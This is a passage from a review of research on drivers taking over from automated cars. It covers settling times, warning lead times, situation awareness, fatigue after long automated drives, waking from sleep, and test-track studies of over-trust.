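| Measure | How researchers calculate it | What a poor value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Lane deviation | Standard deviation of the car's sideways position in its lane | Weaving |
| Steering corrections | How often the driver turns the wheel by a set angle and then at least as far back, within a set time | Overshooting and correcting |
| Peak acceleration | Largest acceleration after the request, from braking, swerving or both combined | A harsh manoeuvre, perhaps near the limit of tyre grip |
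| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value of distance to the obstacle divided by closing speed | A near miss |
| Crashes | Number of collisions | Failure |
| Time to stabilise | Time from takeover until steering or speed stops changing systematically | A long period of adjustment |

All of these measures can mislead. Lane deviation is only useful while the driver is supposed to stay in the lane, because even a smooth lane change raises it. Minimum time to collision is calculated as if neither vehicle will change speed. A car travelling at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind a stationary one, has a time to collision of 0.7 seconds whether or not its driver is already swerving clear. Crashes matter most, but only seven of the papers Cao and colleagues reviewed include crash counts, and small experiments produce few crashes unless the time budget is very short.

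### How long the car takes to settle

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tested drivers in a simulator whose automation switched off either at regular intervals or when an eye tracker detected that they had looked away from the road for too long. According to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, drivers in both conditions needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's lateral position at 70 mph. The car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Merat and colleagues also give a figure of about 15 seconds, based on vehicle and eye-tracking measures, presumably for an earlier stage of regaining control.

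Gruden and colleagues found that driving settled sooner after a takeover. They analysed 704 takeovers from two experiments, with 30 and 28 drivers, in a simulator on a moving platform. The car drove itself through a town while the drivers played a puzzle game on a phone. A tone and a countdown gave them five seconds' notice before they had to deal with pedestrian crossings, a lane change at a junction, a school area or parking. The researchers compared successive time windows after each takeover and counted a measure as settled once its value no longer differed significantly from its value in any later window.

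Drivers' eyes settled on the road within about two seconds. Steering took about eight seconds to settle, and speed took eight to ten. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had not settled when the analysis ended. If a driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the average in the earlier meta-analysis, and steering takes another eight to settle, taking over takes nearly 11 seconds. Gruden and colleagues point out that researchers typically allow drivers about six, so a driver might reach the obstacle before the car is steady.

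Their analysis could not have detected the slow settling that Merat and colleagues reported, because the last window began 12 seconds after the takeover. The analysis also shows when the steering stopped changing, but not when it became as good as in ordinary manual driving. Each driver also had plenty of practice, taking over 8 or 16 times.

Other researchers have used different standards and found longer times. Kim and co-workers, whose work Gruden and colleagues summarise, asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt fully in control. Drivers took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments, and took longer when the accident was on their own side of the road. In an experiment by Zhang and co-workers, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes, which an average settling time would not show.

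### Five seconds' notice or fifty

If drivers are unsteady because they have to rush, much more notice should help. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues tested this with 16 drivers at the University of Nottingham. The simulated car followed a motorway traffic jam at 40 mph. A display warned the driver either 5 or 50 seconds before the automation ended, and drivers could not take over early. The traffic cleared just before the handover, so drivers were free to speed up. Each driver completed four drives, playing Tetris on a tablet in two and doing nothing in particular in the other two.

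Drivers averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute when they had 50 seconds' notice, compared with 60.7 mph when they had 5 seconds' notice. The difference had shrunk by the end of the minute. Pampel and colleagues interpreted the quicker acceleration as a sign that drivers with more notice had understood that the road was clear. That is plausible, but driving faster isn't safer in itself, and measures of how drivers visually scanned the road did not differ significantly.

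The extra notice did not clearly improve lane keeping, and lane deviation over the whole minute did not differ significantly between the conditions. Oddly, unsteadiness was clearest in drivers who had not been playing Tetris. They wandered more in the first five seconds than in the next five after either notice, and after the short notice they were still settling 20 to 25 seconds into manual driving. Drivers who had been playing showed no clear change from one five-second block to the next.

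Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game may have kept drivers mentally active, as Young and Stanton's theory of shrinking attentional capacity would predict. Alternatively, they suggest that drivers with nothing else to do may have turned the wheel to try to switch the automation off, and so started manual driving with the car already moving sideways. With only 16 people, the result could also be due to chance, and the lack of a significant change among the Tetris players does not prove that they were steadier.

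### Rebuilding a picture of the traffic

Besides steering steadily, a driver who takes over must avoid steering into an occupied lane. In *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu (2020) of Delft University of Technology measured how long people need to work out what is around them. Thirty-four people watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway on a computer monitor. The clips showed the view from the driver's seat, including the mirrors. Each lasted 1 to 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. Viewers then placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster or equally fast.

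Viewers got better at counting and placing the cars as the clips got longer, but this improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of relative speed, which drivers need to tell whether a car in the mirror is about to draw level, were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

Lu contrasts this with urgent simulator experiments in which drivers touched the controls after about one second. At 28 metres a second, the speed in the clips, a car travels almost 200 metres in 7 seconds and 560 metres in 20. Lu also cites a simulator study by Samuel and co-workers in which drivers needed at least 8 seconds' notice to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as they did when driving by hand.

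Viewers judged their own awareness poorly. Those who said a clip had been long enough did not reproduce the traffic significantly better than those who said it had been too short. This is a problem for any system that hands over control as soon as the driver chooses to take it.

A driver on the road may need more or less time than the viewers did. The viewers' task was easier than a real takeover because they did not have to put down a phone or steer a car. But it was harder in that they had to remember every car, while a driver who wants to move left mainly needs to know about the left lane. In earlier work with similar clips, Gugerty found that people remembered the most hazardous cars best.

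In Lu's next experiment, 32 people watched traffic clips, some of which ended just behind a car that had braked to a standstill, and chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, only brake or do nothing. Even after watching for nine seconds, they chose correctly in only 75 percent of the hazardous scenes. The hazard did not make them noticeably worse at reconstructing the traffic, except in the one-second clips, where it seems to have kept them from checking the rear-view mirror. Viewers' awareness of the traffic was only weakly to moderately correlated with the accuracy of their decisions, so knowing where the cars are doesn't guarantee a good choice.

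### What predicts speed and what predicts quality

The factors that delay a takeover may differ from those that make people drive badly after it, so a model that predicts only the delay correctly would still mispredict how the driver then steers. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and Engström, 2019) reviews takeover experiments and computer models of drivers to identify which factors matter and which models can account for them.

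*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) examined takeover speed and quality in the same drivers. Fifty-seven people each took over nine times on a simulated motorway, with a crash ahead and a time budget of seven seconds. Traffic density was 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre, and drivers did a memory task at one of three difficulty levels. After each takeover, they rated their situation awareness, their ability to cope and how demanding the task had been. The researchers defined spare capacity as ability minus demand and supplemented these ratings with eye-tracking measures.

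They then trained machine-learning models on 466 takeovers. A basic model used only driver characteristics such as age, experience and driving style. The table shows how much the prediction error fell when they added information about situation awareness or spare capacity.

| Measure predicted | Situation awareness added | Spare capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road | 9.7%* | 1.2% |
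| Time to press the takeover button | 9.2%* | 2.8% |
| Takeover time | 5.6%* | 11.8%* |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4% | 10.0%* |
| Peak acceleration | 0.7% | 13.9%* |
| Peak deceleration | 2.6% | 13.1%* |
| Minimum time to collision | −0.8% | 3.0% |

*Statistically significant improvement.

Situation awareness helped predict how soon drivers looked up and pressed the button. Spare capacity better predicted how abruptly they steered, accelerated and braked. Neither helped predict minimum time to collision. Liang and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments, by Agrawal and Peeta and by Jia and co-workers, in which better awareness did not reliably lead to better takeovers.

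The pattern is suggestive, but the causes could run the other way. Drivers gave their ratings after the takeover, and someone who has just swerved violently will probably say the task was hard. The distinction between the two concepts is also partly a matter of labelling. Liang and colleagues counted time spent looking at side mirrors as a sign of spare capacity, although drivers become aware of traffic by checking their mirrors. The models did not include traffic density as an input, so they do not show how much busy traffic by itself worsens a takeover.

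### Hurry, awareness or steering out of practice

Hurry alone can explain a lot of rough handling. In an idealised lane change, where sideways acceleration follows a single smooth sine wave, the peak is

a = 2πw/T²,

where w is the sideways distance and T the time the manoeuvre takes. Moving 3.5 metres sideways in four seconds requires a peak of 1.4 m/s². In two seconds it requires 5.5 m/s², so a driver who starts late has to manoeuvre harshly, however skilled or well informed. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment by Sanghavi and co-workers in which drivers reacted fastest with a time budget of three seconds but most safely with seven.

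But time pressure doesn't fully explain why people manoeuvre more harshly after taking over. In the small experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers taking over from automation with a 7-second time budget manoeuvred more harshly than manual drivers with 5 seconds, even though both groups had about 4 seconds left after their first input.

The automated drivers may have lacked the situation awareness that the manual drivers had from watching the road. Pampel and colleagues describe an experiment by Louw, Merat and Jamson in which people avoided an obstacle later and more aggressively after brief automated driving than in manual driving, even if they had no distracting task. Those who had been watching the road during automation swerved less sharply than those who had not, but they still did not match manual driving.

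In another of Lu's experiments, 41 drivers approached pedestrian crossings in a simulator. In one condition, the car asked them to watch the road 12 seconds before reaching each crossing. It issued a takeover request only if pedestrians crossed, 5 seconds before the car would have hit them. Drivers took over better with the early prompt than with the takeover request alone. They had the same amount of time after the request in both conditions, which suggests that the prompt helped by making them more aware of the road. But it also gave them a chance to put their hands and feet in position.

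Drivers may also lose some of their feel for how far the car moves when they turn the wheel, because they are no longer making the small corrections that refresh it. This would be Bainbridge's concern about timing and gain, but over minutes instead of years. If so, drivers should weave after taking over even on an empty road, with plenty of notice and no distraction, and the weaving should fade after a few corrections.

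The undistracted Nottingham drivers with 50 seconds' notice fit that description, but they may have been turning the wheel to switch the automation off. Experiments on distraction disagree. Eriksson and Stanton found that reading slowed drivers' reactions without making their steering more variable afterwards, which suggests that steering does not depend much on awareness. But Choi and co-workers found that a visual task did make steering more variable, even after the lane change was over. A cleaner test of calibration would have all the drivers watch the road, let only some of them steer, and then measure lane keeping with no traffic or deadline. For now, calibration is a reasonable guess, but hurry and awareness have better experimental support.

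### What simulators leave out

A driver in a real car feels it start to turn or slide. Liang and colleagues' simulator did not move, so their drivers could only see what the car was doing. Gruden and colleagues used a moving platform, but its forces only approximate those in a real car. Without the usual cues, drivers might notice a drift later and correct it too much, both in manual driving and after a takeover. A comparison with manual drivers in the same simulator is therefore more trustworthy than an absolute settling time.

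Simulators also lack real danger, which might make people careless or make them swerve harder than they would dare to on a real motorway. Gruden and colleagues acknowledge that simulators may not reproduce the stress and distractions of the road. In Liang and colleagues' study, drivers also knew that a takeover request was coming, and it came after no more than a minute of automated driving. Test-track experiments, such as those by Pipkorn and colleagues, include physical motion and some of the risk.

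## Driving simulators: what longer automated drives do to the driver

In most of the experiments described so far, people took over after 15 minutes or less of automated driving. Motorway journeys can last for hours, and a driver who has been watching a film for an hour may be less fit to take over than one who let go of the wheel five minutes ago. A few research groups have tested this with longer automated drives, usually between 20 minutes and an hour, and in one case two hours.

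Those drives are long only by laboratory standards. The experiments test the driver's momentary state, such as drowsiness or boredom, not skill decay over months or years.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues write in *Automation Aftereffects* that earlier simulator studies suggest people drive worse after longer automated drives, but they did not find this themselves on a test track. The simulator results also conflict.

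### An hour of films

*Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance* (Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that long automated drives harm takeovers. Thirty people each completed automated drives of 10 minutes, an hour and another 10 minutes, in that order, in a moving simulator. They watched a film of their choice throughout, and each drive ended with a takeover request. After the hour-long drive, they were drowsier, reacted more slowly and avoided the hazard with a sharper manoeuvre than after a short drive.

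A driver who reacts slowly may be checking the surroundings carefully first. Caution is a less plausible explanation if the driver then swerves sharply, although some of the sharpness would come from starting late.

Because the order was fixed, the effect of each drive's length is mixed up with the effect of its place in the session. Practice cannot explain why people did worse after the hour than after the first 10 minutes, because they had already taken over once by then. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, second takeovers were about a second faster than first ones, so this comparison probably understates the harm from the longer drive. Steadily increasing tiredness doesn't fit well either, because it should have made the last takeover the worst.

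The comparison with the final 10 minutes is less convincing. By then drivers had practised twice and had recently been through an emergency, so they might have done better whatever the length of the drive. Because the order was fixed, surprise could also explain the result. After a first drive of 10 minutes, drivers may have expected the next request at about the same point and stopped waiting for it long before the hour was up. Starting half the drivers with the long drive would have helped with both problems.

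Bourrelly and colleagues recommend several short automated periods over one long one. This recommendation is plausible, but they did not compare an unbroken hour of automated driving with an hour split into six parts.

### Half an hour, or a second hour

Half an hour of automated driving with nothing to do had no clear effect on takeover performance in an experiment at the Technical University of Munich. Radlmayr (2020), in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed data from 57 people in a simulator that did not move. Thirty-nine sat in an automated car with no other task, and 18 drove by hand for comparison. Each person in the automated car took over once after 30 minutes and twice after 5 minutes, with a time budget of 7 seconds. Radlmayr varied the order of the drives and of the three situations that ended them: a crash blocking the lane, roadworks, and an interchange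 where the driver had to change lanes to take the exit.

On an empty road, takeover time averaged 1.76 and 1.95 seconds after the two short drives and 2.23 seconds after the long one, but the rise was not statistically significant. In traffic, the averages were 2.00, 1.99 and 1.93 seconds. Time to collision and acceleration also did not change significantly with the length of the drive. The situation made much more difference, with drivers on the empty road taking an average of 1.40 seconds at the interchange and 2.60 at the roadworks.

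Drivers were only slightly drowsier after the half-hour. Their eyes were at least 80 percent closed for a little more of the time, but they didn't blink for longer or less often. They also shifted around more in their seats, which might only mean they were uncomfortable. Radlmayr suggests the takeover request was enough to offset such small changes.

However, the experiment was so small that it could easily have missed a half-second delay, which would matter in an emergency. Averaged over all 39 people, takeover time was about 0.16 seconds longer after 30 minutes than after 5. Individual times varied by about a second, so a rough 95 percent range for the difference runs from a quarter of a second faster to a little over half a second slower, if each driver's repeated times are treated as unrelated.

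Another experiment at the same university compared takeovers after 5 and 20 minutes of automated driving. The researchers associated the 20-minute drive and a visual search task with slower reactions, but accelerations and time to collision did not change significantly. They concluded that the length of the drive did not influence takeover performance. Drivers' gaze behaviour did change over the 20 minutes.

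*From partial and high automation to manual driving* (Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues, 2018) tested much longer drives. Sixty-four people spent either one or two hours in a moving simulator, using one of two systems. The first, partial automation, warned drivers who took both hands off the wheel for several seconds. The second let them keep their hands off permanently and issued a takeover request, as conditional automation does. Drivers brought their own smartphones and readily used them for activities such as reading and social media.

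At the end of the drive, the car in front suddenly braked. Drivers with partial automation got no takeover request. Those with the more advanced system got one with a lead time of 8 seconds, and the car in front braked just after they switched the automation off.

People performed no worse after two hours than after one, whichever system they had used. But this comparison would miss any decline within the first hour, which is when Bourrelly and colleagues found one. Both results could be correct if performance declines mostly in the first hour and then levels off, at least in people who have their phones to occupy them. The groups were also small, with only 16 people for each combination of system and duration if participants were split evenly.

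Naujoks and colleagues also rated each driver's drowsiness from video. With partial automation, drowsier drivers handled the braking event worse, but with the more advanced system drowsiness made no difference. Theories of vigilance would predict this, because a drowsy driver who gets a takeover request doesn't have to notice the problem unaided. But the drivers who got a request had also switched off the automation by the time the car in front braked, so they had probably already begun looking at the road and getting their hands and feet into position.

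### Time or tedium

A long automated drive leaves people without manual control for longer, and it usually also makes them bored and tired. To separate the effect of time from that of fatigue, researchers have to keep drivers in the car for equally long but in different states. Two experiments did this by giving drivers either a monotonous monitoring task or an engaging quiz. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues summarise both experiments as part of a wider review in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*.

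In the first experiment, 56 people completed one ride with each task. After 25 minutes, neither takeover times nor drivers' use of the controls differed between tasks.

The second study, *Effects of Task-Induced Fatigue in Prolonged Conditional Automated Driving* (Jarosch, Bellem and Bengler, 2019), extended the uninterrupted drive to 50 minutes. This time the task affected how quickly drivers responded. After the monotonous task, drivers took an average of 1.18 seconds to look at the road and 2.33 seconds to start braking, compared with 0.85 and 1.71 seconds after the quiz. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in the extra 0.62 seconds before braking. More than half of that extra delay came before drivers looked at the road. Four drivers collided with the obstacle after the monotonous task and two after the quiz, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

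Everyone in the second experiment had gone equally long without driving, so time alone cannot explain the difference. But 25 minutes of monotony did no measurable harm, so monotony needed time to have an effect.

However, an engaging task may reduce the effect of time without removing it. *Is It the Duration of the Ride or the Non-driving Related Task?* (Jarosch and Bengler, 2019) compared takeovers from two BMW simulator studies, presumably the same pair, that differed only in the length of the automated drive. Three trained raters scored videos of the takeovers. The paper concluded that the length of the ride seemed to matter more than the task, and that such situations could cause problems for a majority of participants. If so, people doing the quiz probably also took over less well after the longer drive. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of tasks, because the short and long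 drives came from separate studies, and other differences between those studies may have affected the ratings.

*The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue* (Coyne, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 minutes of automated driving without a task to a period of manual driving and to automated driving with the N-back task, in which people compare each item in a series with one presented a set number of steps earlier. Fatigue was significantly higher after the 50 minutes without a task than in either of the other conditions. Eighty percent of participants showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Their heart rates fell and they blinked more often. These main findings are about the driver's state, and Radlmayr's experiment illustrates that a measurable change in state does not necessarily lead to a worse takeover.

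In a doctoral thesis, *Merging psychology and technology*, Coyne (2025) used machine learning to track drivers' physiological signals and found that fatigue came in a series of peaks separated by brief recoveries, rather than rising steadily. Two drivers could therefore be in quite different states when asked to take over after equally long drives, and the same driver's state could change within a few minutes.

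It is less certain that automation makes drivers drowsier than driving a boring road by hand. Pan, Logan and colleagues, in *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, warn that automation may worsen drowsiness. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, raise the possibility that drivers tire faster with automation than when driving by hand, and Radlmayr lists their experiment among those that found increased drowsiness after long automated drives. But in a 15-minute experiment by Schömig and co-workers, described by Jarosch and colleagues, drowsiness clearly increased both in people driving by hand and in people who had nothing to do while the car drove, and stayed low only in those who had a quiz.

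### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Time in automated driving | Drivers and task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schömig and co-workers | 15 min | Quiz, no task or manual driving | More drowsiness without the quiz, no difference in takeover quality |
| Munich comparison | 5 or 20 min | Included a visual search task | Some slower reactions, no significant change in acceleration or time to collision |
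| Radlmayr | 5 or 30 min | 39 drivers with no task, plus 18 driving by hand | Slightly more drowsiness, no significant change in takeovers |
| First monotony experiment | 25 min | 56 drivers, monotonous task and quiz | No difference between tasks |
| Jarosch, Bellem and Bengler | 50 min | Monotonous task or quiz | Braking 0.62 s later after the monotonous task |
| Coyne and colleagues | 50 min | No task, compared with N-back and manual driving | More fatigue, signs of sleepiness in 80 percent |
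| Bourrelly and colleagues | 10 min or 1 h | 30 drivers watching films | Slower reactions, sharper avoidance, more drowsiness |
| Naujoks and colleagues | 1 or 2 h | 64 drivers with their own phones | No effect of duration |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the durations are compared. The comparisons that found little or no effect included either no drives longer than 30 minutes or none shorter than an hour. The two that found clearly worse takeovers tested people after 50 minutes and an hour, when they had been watching a film or doing something tedious. These results are consistent if performance falls mainly between about half an hour and an hour, and mainly in people with little to keep them alert. However, this pattern rests on a handful of small experiments, and nobody has tested the same people at 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes.

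Short time budgets may also hide differences in drivers' states. Jarosch and colleagues point out that everyone has to hurry in a very urgent situation, so small differences may not show up in response times. Past a certain point, people can respond quickly only by controlling the car less well. Many of the experiments used urgent situations. Radlmayr gave drivers 7 seconds to take over, and Naujoks and colleagues gave them 8. However, if Radlmayr's drivers had made up for drowsiness by hurrying, they should have braked or swerved harder after the 30-minute drive, and they did not do so significantly. More likely, they were barely drowsy.

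The studies also measured different parts of a takeover. Bourrelly and colleagues timed the response to the request and examined the manoeuvre that followed. Naujoks and colleagues tested how drivers with the more advanced system coped with a hazard after switching the automation off, so a slow response to the request would not necessarily have worsened the drivers' results.

The average harm appears to be modest. The delay of 0.62 seconds after the monotonous task is less than half of the 1.33 seconds that Zhang and colleagues attributed to handheld devices. But averages are a poor guide to how drivers perform when they are fighting to stay awake, as almost half of the drivers in Coyne and colleagues' experiment were. Some of those drivers would presumably fall asleep on a longer journey, and their takeovers would be very different from the ones included in these averages.

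### Keeping drivers busy

An engaging non-driving task is an obvious way to counter drowsiness, and it requires no new equipment. Coyne pooled earlier studies and found that such tasks raised physiological arousal during conditionally automated driving. The quiz in Schömig and co-workers' experiment kept people alert, and the quiz in the 50-minute experiment was associated with faster braking. In another experiment that Jarosch and colleagues review, drivers braked faster in a critical takeover if they were on the phone than if they had nothing to do.

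However, a task that keeps the driver alert may also occupy the driver's hands. A handheld device could then slow the takeover more than the alertness speeds it up, so a quiz on a fixed screen seems better.

A task can also be too engaging. Wandtner and co-workers paid people for each text they finished typing on a mounted tablet, then issued a takeover request when only a few characters remained. Drivers kept typing after the request in about 70 percent of the texts and took over with one hand on the wheel. They kept the car in its lane less well, even though they had 8 seconds before a sharp bend and there was no other traffic. Naujoks and colleagues found that drivers using partial automation performed worse when the task was more appealing, but better when it was more visually or mentally demanding. These two effects are compatible if a demanding task keeps people awake and an appealing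 one makes them reluctant to stop.

According to Jarosch and colleagues, locking the task when the takeover request starts can speed up the driver's response. UN Regulation No. 157 already requires this for the car's own screens. Drivers might also take over faster from a task they have chosen. In an experiment by Zeeb, people took over in 2.4 seconds after a task they chose and in 3 seconds after the same type of task when it was compulsory.

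Choosing the right task may not matter much on a short drive. In a second experiment, Radlmayr gave drivers a visual search task, a memory task or a toy with shapes to sort by touch inside a bag. The tasks measurably changed the drivers' state but didn't affect takeover performance. In the combined data from both experiments, takeover time and braking depended strongly on the individual driver, so a task that keeps one person alert might do little for another.

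Even so, a game is unsuitable for partial automation, where drivers most need protection from boredom but have to watch the road.

### Waking up to a takeover request

Sleep is the extreme case of a driver being in the wrong state to take over. Even after waking, people go through sleep inertia, a period of impaired alertness and performance. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied sleep inertia in 24 people aged 22 to 66, who came to a simulator on three evenings after sleeping an average of about four hours the night before. When they switched on the automation, the seat reclined to 45 degrees, and they had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep. On one of the evenings, they first did a five-minute automated drive awake, listening to a podcast.

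Each drive ended with a tone, a red steering wheel on the display and a voice telling the driver to take over promptly because the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. The seat automatically returned upright. The driver then had to press a button on the steering wheel to take control. If the driver didn't press it within 30 seconds, a continuous alarm sounded and the car came to a standstill. The takeover was easy, on a straight rural road without traffic. The driver then drove manually through a town for 5 to 10 minutes.

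The researchers could control how long drivers had to sleep but not how deeply they slept, so they grouped the takeovers by sleep stage in the last 30 seconds before the request. Of the 72 naps, 10 ended in N1, the lightest stage, 34 in N2, and 3 in N3, the deepest. In 20 cases the driver was already awake, and in 5 the recording was too noisy to tell.

Takeovers took 16.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If individual times follow the log-normal distribution used earlier for the slow drivers, about 87 percent of takeovers would take longer than 10 seconds and about 4 percent longer than 30. Besides sleepiness, likely reasons for the long times are that the seat had to rise, the road was empty, and the voice had just told drivers that they had half a minute. Still, UN Regulation No. 157, which is written for drivers who stay awake, guarantees only 10 seconds before the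 car normally begins to stop, and most of these takeovers would have taken longer than that.

In an earlier analysis of the same drives, the length of the nap had little influence on driving afterwards, and the sleep stage people woke from mattered more. They made more driving errors after waking from N2 or N3 than when they had already been awake. But takeover times were longest after N1, the lightest sleep stage, while the increase after N2 and N3 was not statistically significant. The N1 result may not replicate, because it is based on only 10 awakenings.

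Tomzig and colleagues use the term "arousal paradox" for their finding that drivers woken from N2 or N3 sleep showed signs of both sleepiness and high activation. Arousal means how activated a person is, from deep sleep to high stress, and some theories treat it as a single state that shows up in the same way throughout the body. Compared with when they had been awake before the takeover request, the woken drivers felt sleepier and had more of the slow brain waves typical of sleep. Yet they also had more of the fast brain waves associated with effort, and their hearts beat about 9.5 times a minute faster in the first half-minute of manual driving. The same person's heart also tended to beat faster when slow-wave activity was higher.

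Tomzig and colleagues suggest that stress is the reason, because a person who wakes to an alarm and has to take over a moving car can tell that they are thinking too slowly to do it well. Stress might also explain the odd takeover times, if people woken from deeper sleep rushed to press the button. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the experiment had no condition in which people woke up without having to do anything. Movement or the warning sound may also have contaminated the brain recordings during the takeover, although that should have affected the recordings for all sleep stages to some extent.

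The differences in brain activity were no longer significant after the first 30 seconds of manual driving, but drivers made the extra errors over a drive of several minutes. Either the electrodes at the back of the head missed some of the sleep inertia, or driving performance takes longer to recover than brain activity. The true effects may also be larger, because the comparison was with people who were awake but short of sleep, and hardly anyone woke from deep sleep (N3).

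Tomzig and colleagues recommend waking people some time before they have to take over, but did not test how long that should be. The sleepers in the simulator had 30 seconds to take over. Under the aviation guidelines they cite, pilots should wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty.

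## Test tracks and public roads: takeovers in real cars

Real cars have the motion and danger that simulators lack, but they also limit what researchers can safely test. Most real-car experiments therefore use closed tracks or easy takeovers in ordinary traffic, often with fewer than 20 drivers.

### A takeover with time to spare

Pipkorn and colleagues tested 17 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, on a test track near Gothenburg. The car appeared to drive itself, but a second driver controlled it from the back seat, a method researchers call Wizard of Oz. Participants followed a robot-controlled car at up to about 70 km/h and played a game on a dashboard tablet while the automation was on. They took two automated drives, one lasting 4.5 minutes and the other 14, and about half did the longer drive first.

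Each automated drive ended with a takeover request, which consisted of a tone, a tightening seat belt and a message. To take over, drivers had to hold down two steering-wheel buttons for 0.6 seconds. Five to seven seconds after the request, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed traffic cones set out to imitate roadworks. Drivers reached the first cone 9 to 11 seconds after the request. They had to steer carefully between the cones but did not need to make an emergency manoeuvre.

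| Average | Driving by hand | After 4.5 min automated | After 14 min automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to switch the automation off | | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |
| Time left to the first cone when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Highest speed | 64.7 km/h | 68.1 km/h | 68.0 km/h |
| Peak forward acceleration | 0.85 m/s² | 1.04 m/s² | 1.17 m/s² |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |

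Nobody crashed. Drivers took longer to switch the automation off after the longer drive, mostly because four of them let go of the buttons too early and had to try again. Without those four, the average time was 3.12 seconds, 0.2 seconds longer than after the short drive. The four had practised the procedure less than an hour earlier, but Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that they forgot to hold the buttons down, or were so absorbed in the game that they clicked them as they would in an ordinary car.

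Accelerations after automation were about 1.2 to 1.3 times those in manual driving, compared with two to three times in the simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues. They also stayed well below 4 m/s², the approximate threshold for an evasive steering manoeuvre. Higher speed probably caused some of the increase. Pipkorn and colleagues think drivers slowed down while finding the pedals and then sped up to catch the car ahead. On the same path, sideways acceleration rises with the square of speed, so going from 64.7 to 68 km/h would raise it by about 11 percent. That is roughly half of the increase after the long drive and about three quarters of the increase after the short one. The calculation is rough, because drivers may not have reached their highest speed where they were steering hardest, but it suggests that lost steering skill explains little of the increase.

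Pipkorn and colleagues offer two explanations for these small effects. One is that simulators exaggerate the harm from automation because they reproduce the car's motion poorly or not at all. The other is the timing of the request. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, the crash scene appeared at the same moment as the request, which left drivers no time to get ready. On the test track, almost all drivers had their hands on the wheel and the automation off before they could see the cones. They then had about 4 seconds before reaching the cones, which put them in much the same position as someone who had been driving by hand all along.

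The timing explanation is more convincing, because it directly explains why drivers steered no later than in manual driving. But Pipkorn and colleagues recommend running the same test in a simulator and on a track, which nobody had done. Practice may also have hidden some of the harm. Every participant drove through the cones twice by hand before facing them after automation, and the manual drive used for comparison was always the second of the four. Seventeen people without a crash are too few to rule out a substantial risk. Counting each driver once, the true crash rate in this mild situation could be as high as about 16 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

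### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it anyway

Drivers did much worse on the same track when they had to notice the problem themselves. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees in three experiments. The employees followed another car for 30 minutes while partial automation steered and controlled the speed almost perfectly. The lead car then swerved around an obstacle, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car.

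In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise, and the test car braked for the obstacle by itself. Six of them steered. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

Victor and colleagues then tried to keep drivers engaged. The other 76 participants learned about the system's limits, 16 of them from a written manual and 60 in a classroom session about a week beforehand. They also received reminders if they looked away too much. This time the car did not brake or warn them. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28 percent) still hit the obstacle.

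Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues reconstructed those last seconds from video in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead of the test car, disappeared behind the leading car, and reappeared about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, ahead. At 70 km/h, a driver who braked one second after it reappeared would have had about 40 metres left and could have stopped by braking at a steady 4.7 m/s². The drivers who crashed never braked. About half of them never steered, and a third never put their hands on the wheel.

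Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Of the 30 drivers under this rule, 9 crashed (30 percent), compared with 12 of the 46 without it (26 percent). The rule also did not make drivers steer significantly earlier. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that it might still help in other situations, such as when the automation suddenly steers the wrong way.

The clearest difference was in trust. After the event, participants rated how far they had trusted the car to handle it. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, while none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Both groups first showed surprise around 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but the high-trust drivers typically began steering only 1.1 seconds before it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. The delay therefore came mainly from deciding whether to act.

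Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, meaning that the driver expects the car to do something it will not do. In manual driving, drivers know they must brake or steer when an obstacle grows larger in the windscreen. Drivers who expect the automation to respond can mistake the same sight for the normal start of an automatic manoeuvre. By the time they realise the car will not react, they may have less than a second left. According to a follow-up analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act, although they had been told otherwise.

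The trust ratings may be biased because participants gave them after the event, when those who had hit the obstacle had a reason to say they trusted the car. Trust also cannot be the whole explanation, since 25 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Most of those who crashed had also paid relatively little attention to the road during the half-hour, even with the reminders. The test setting could have made people passive as well. Some participants in the second experiment said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the object probably would not have been dangerous.

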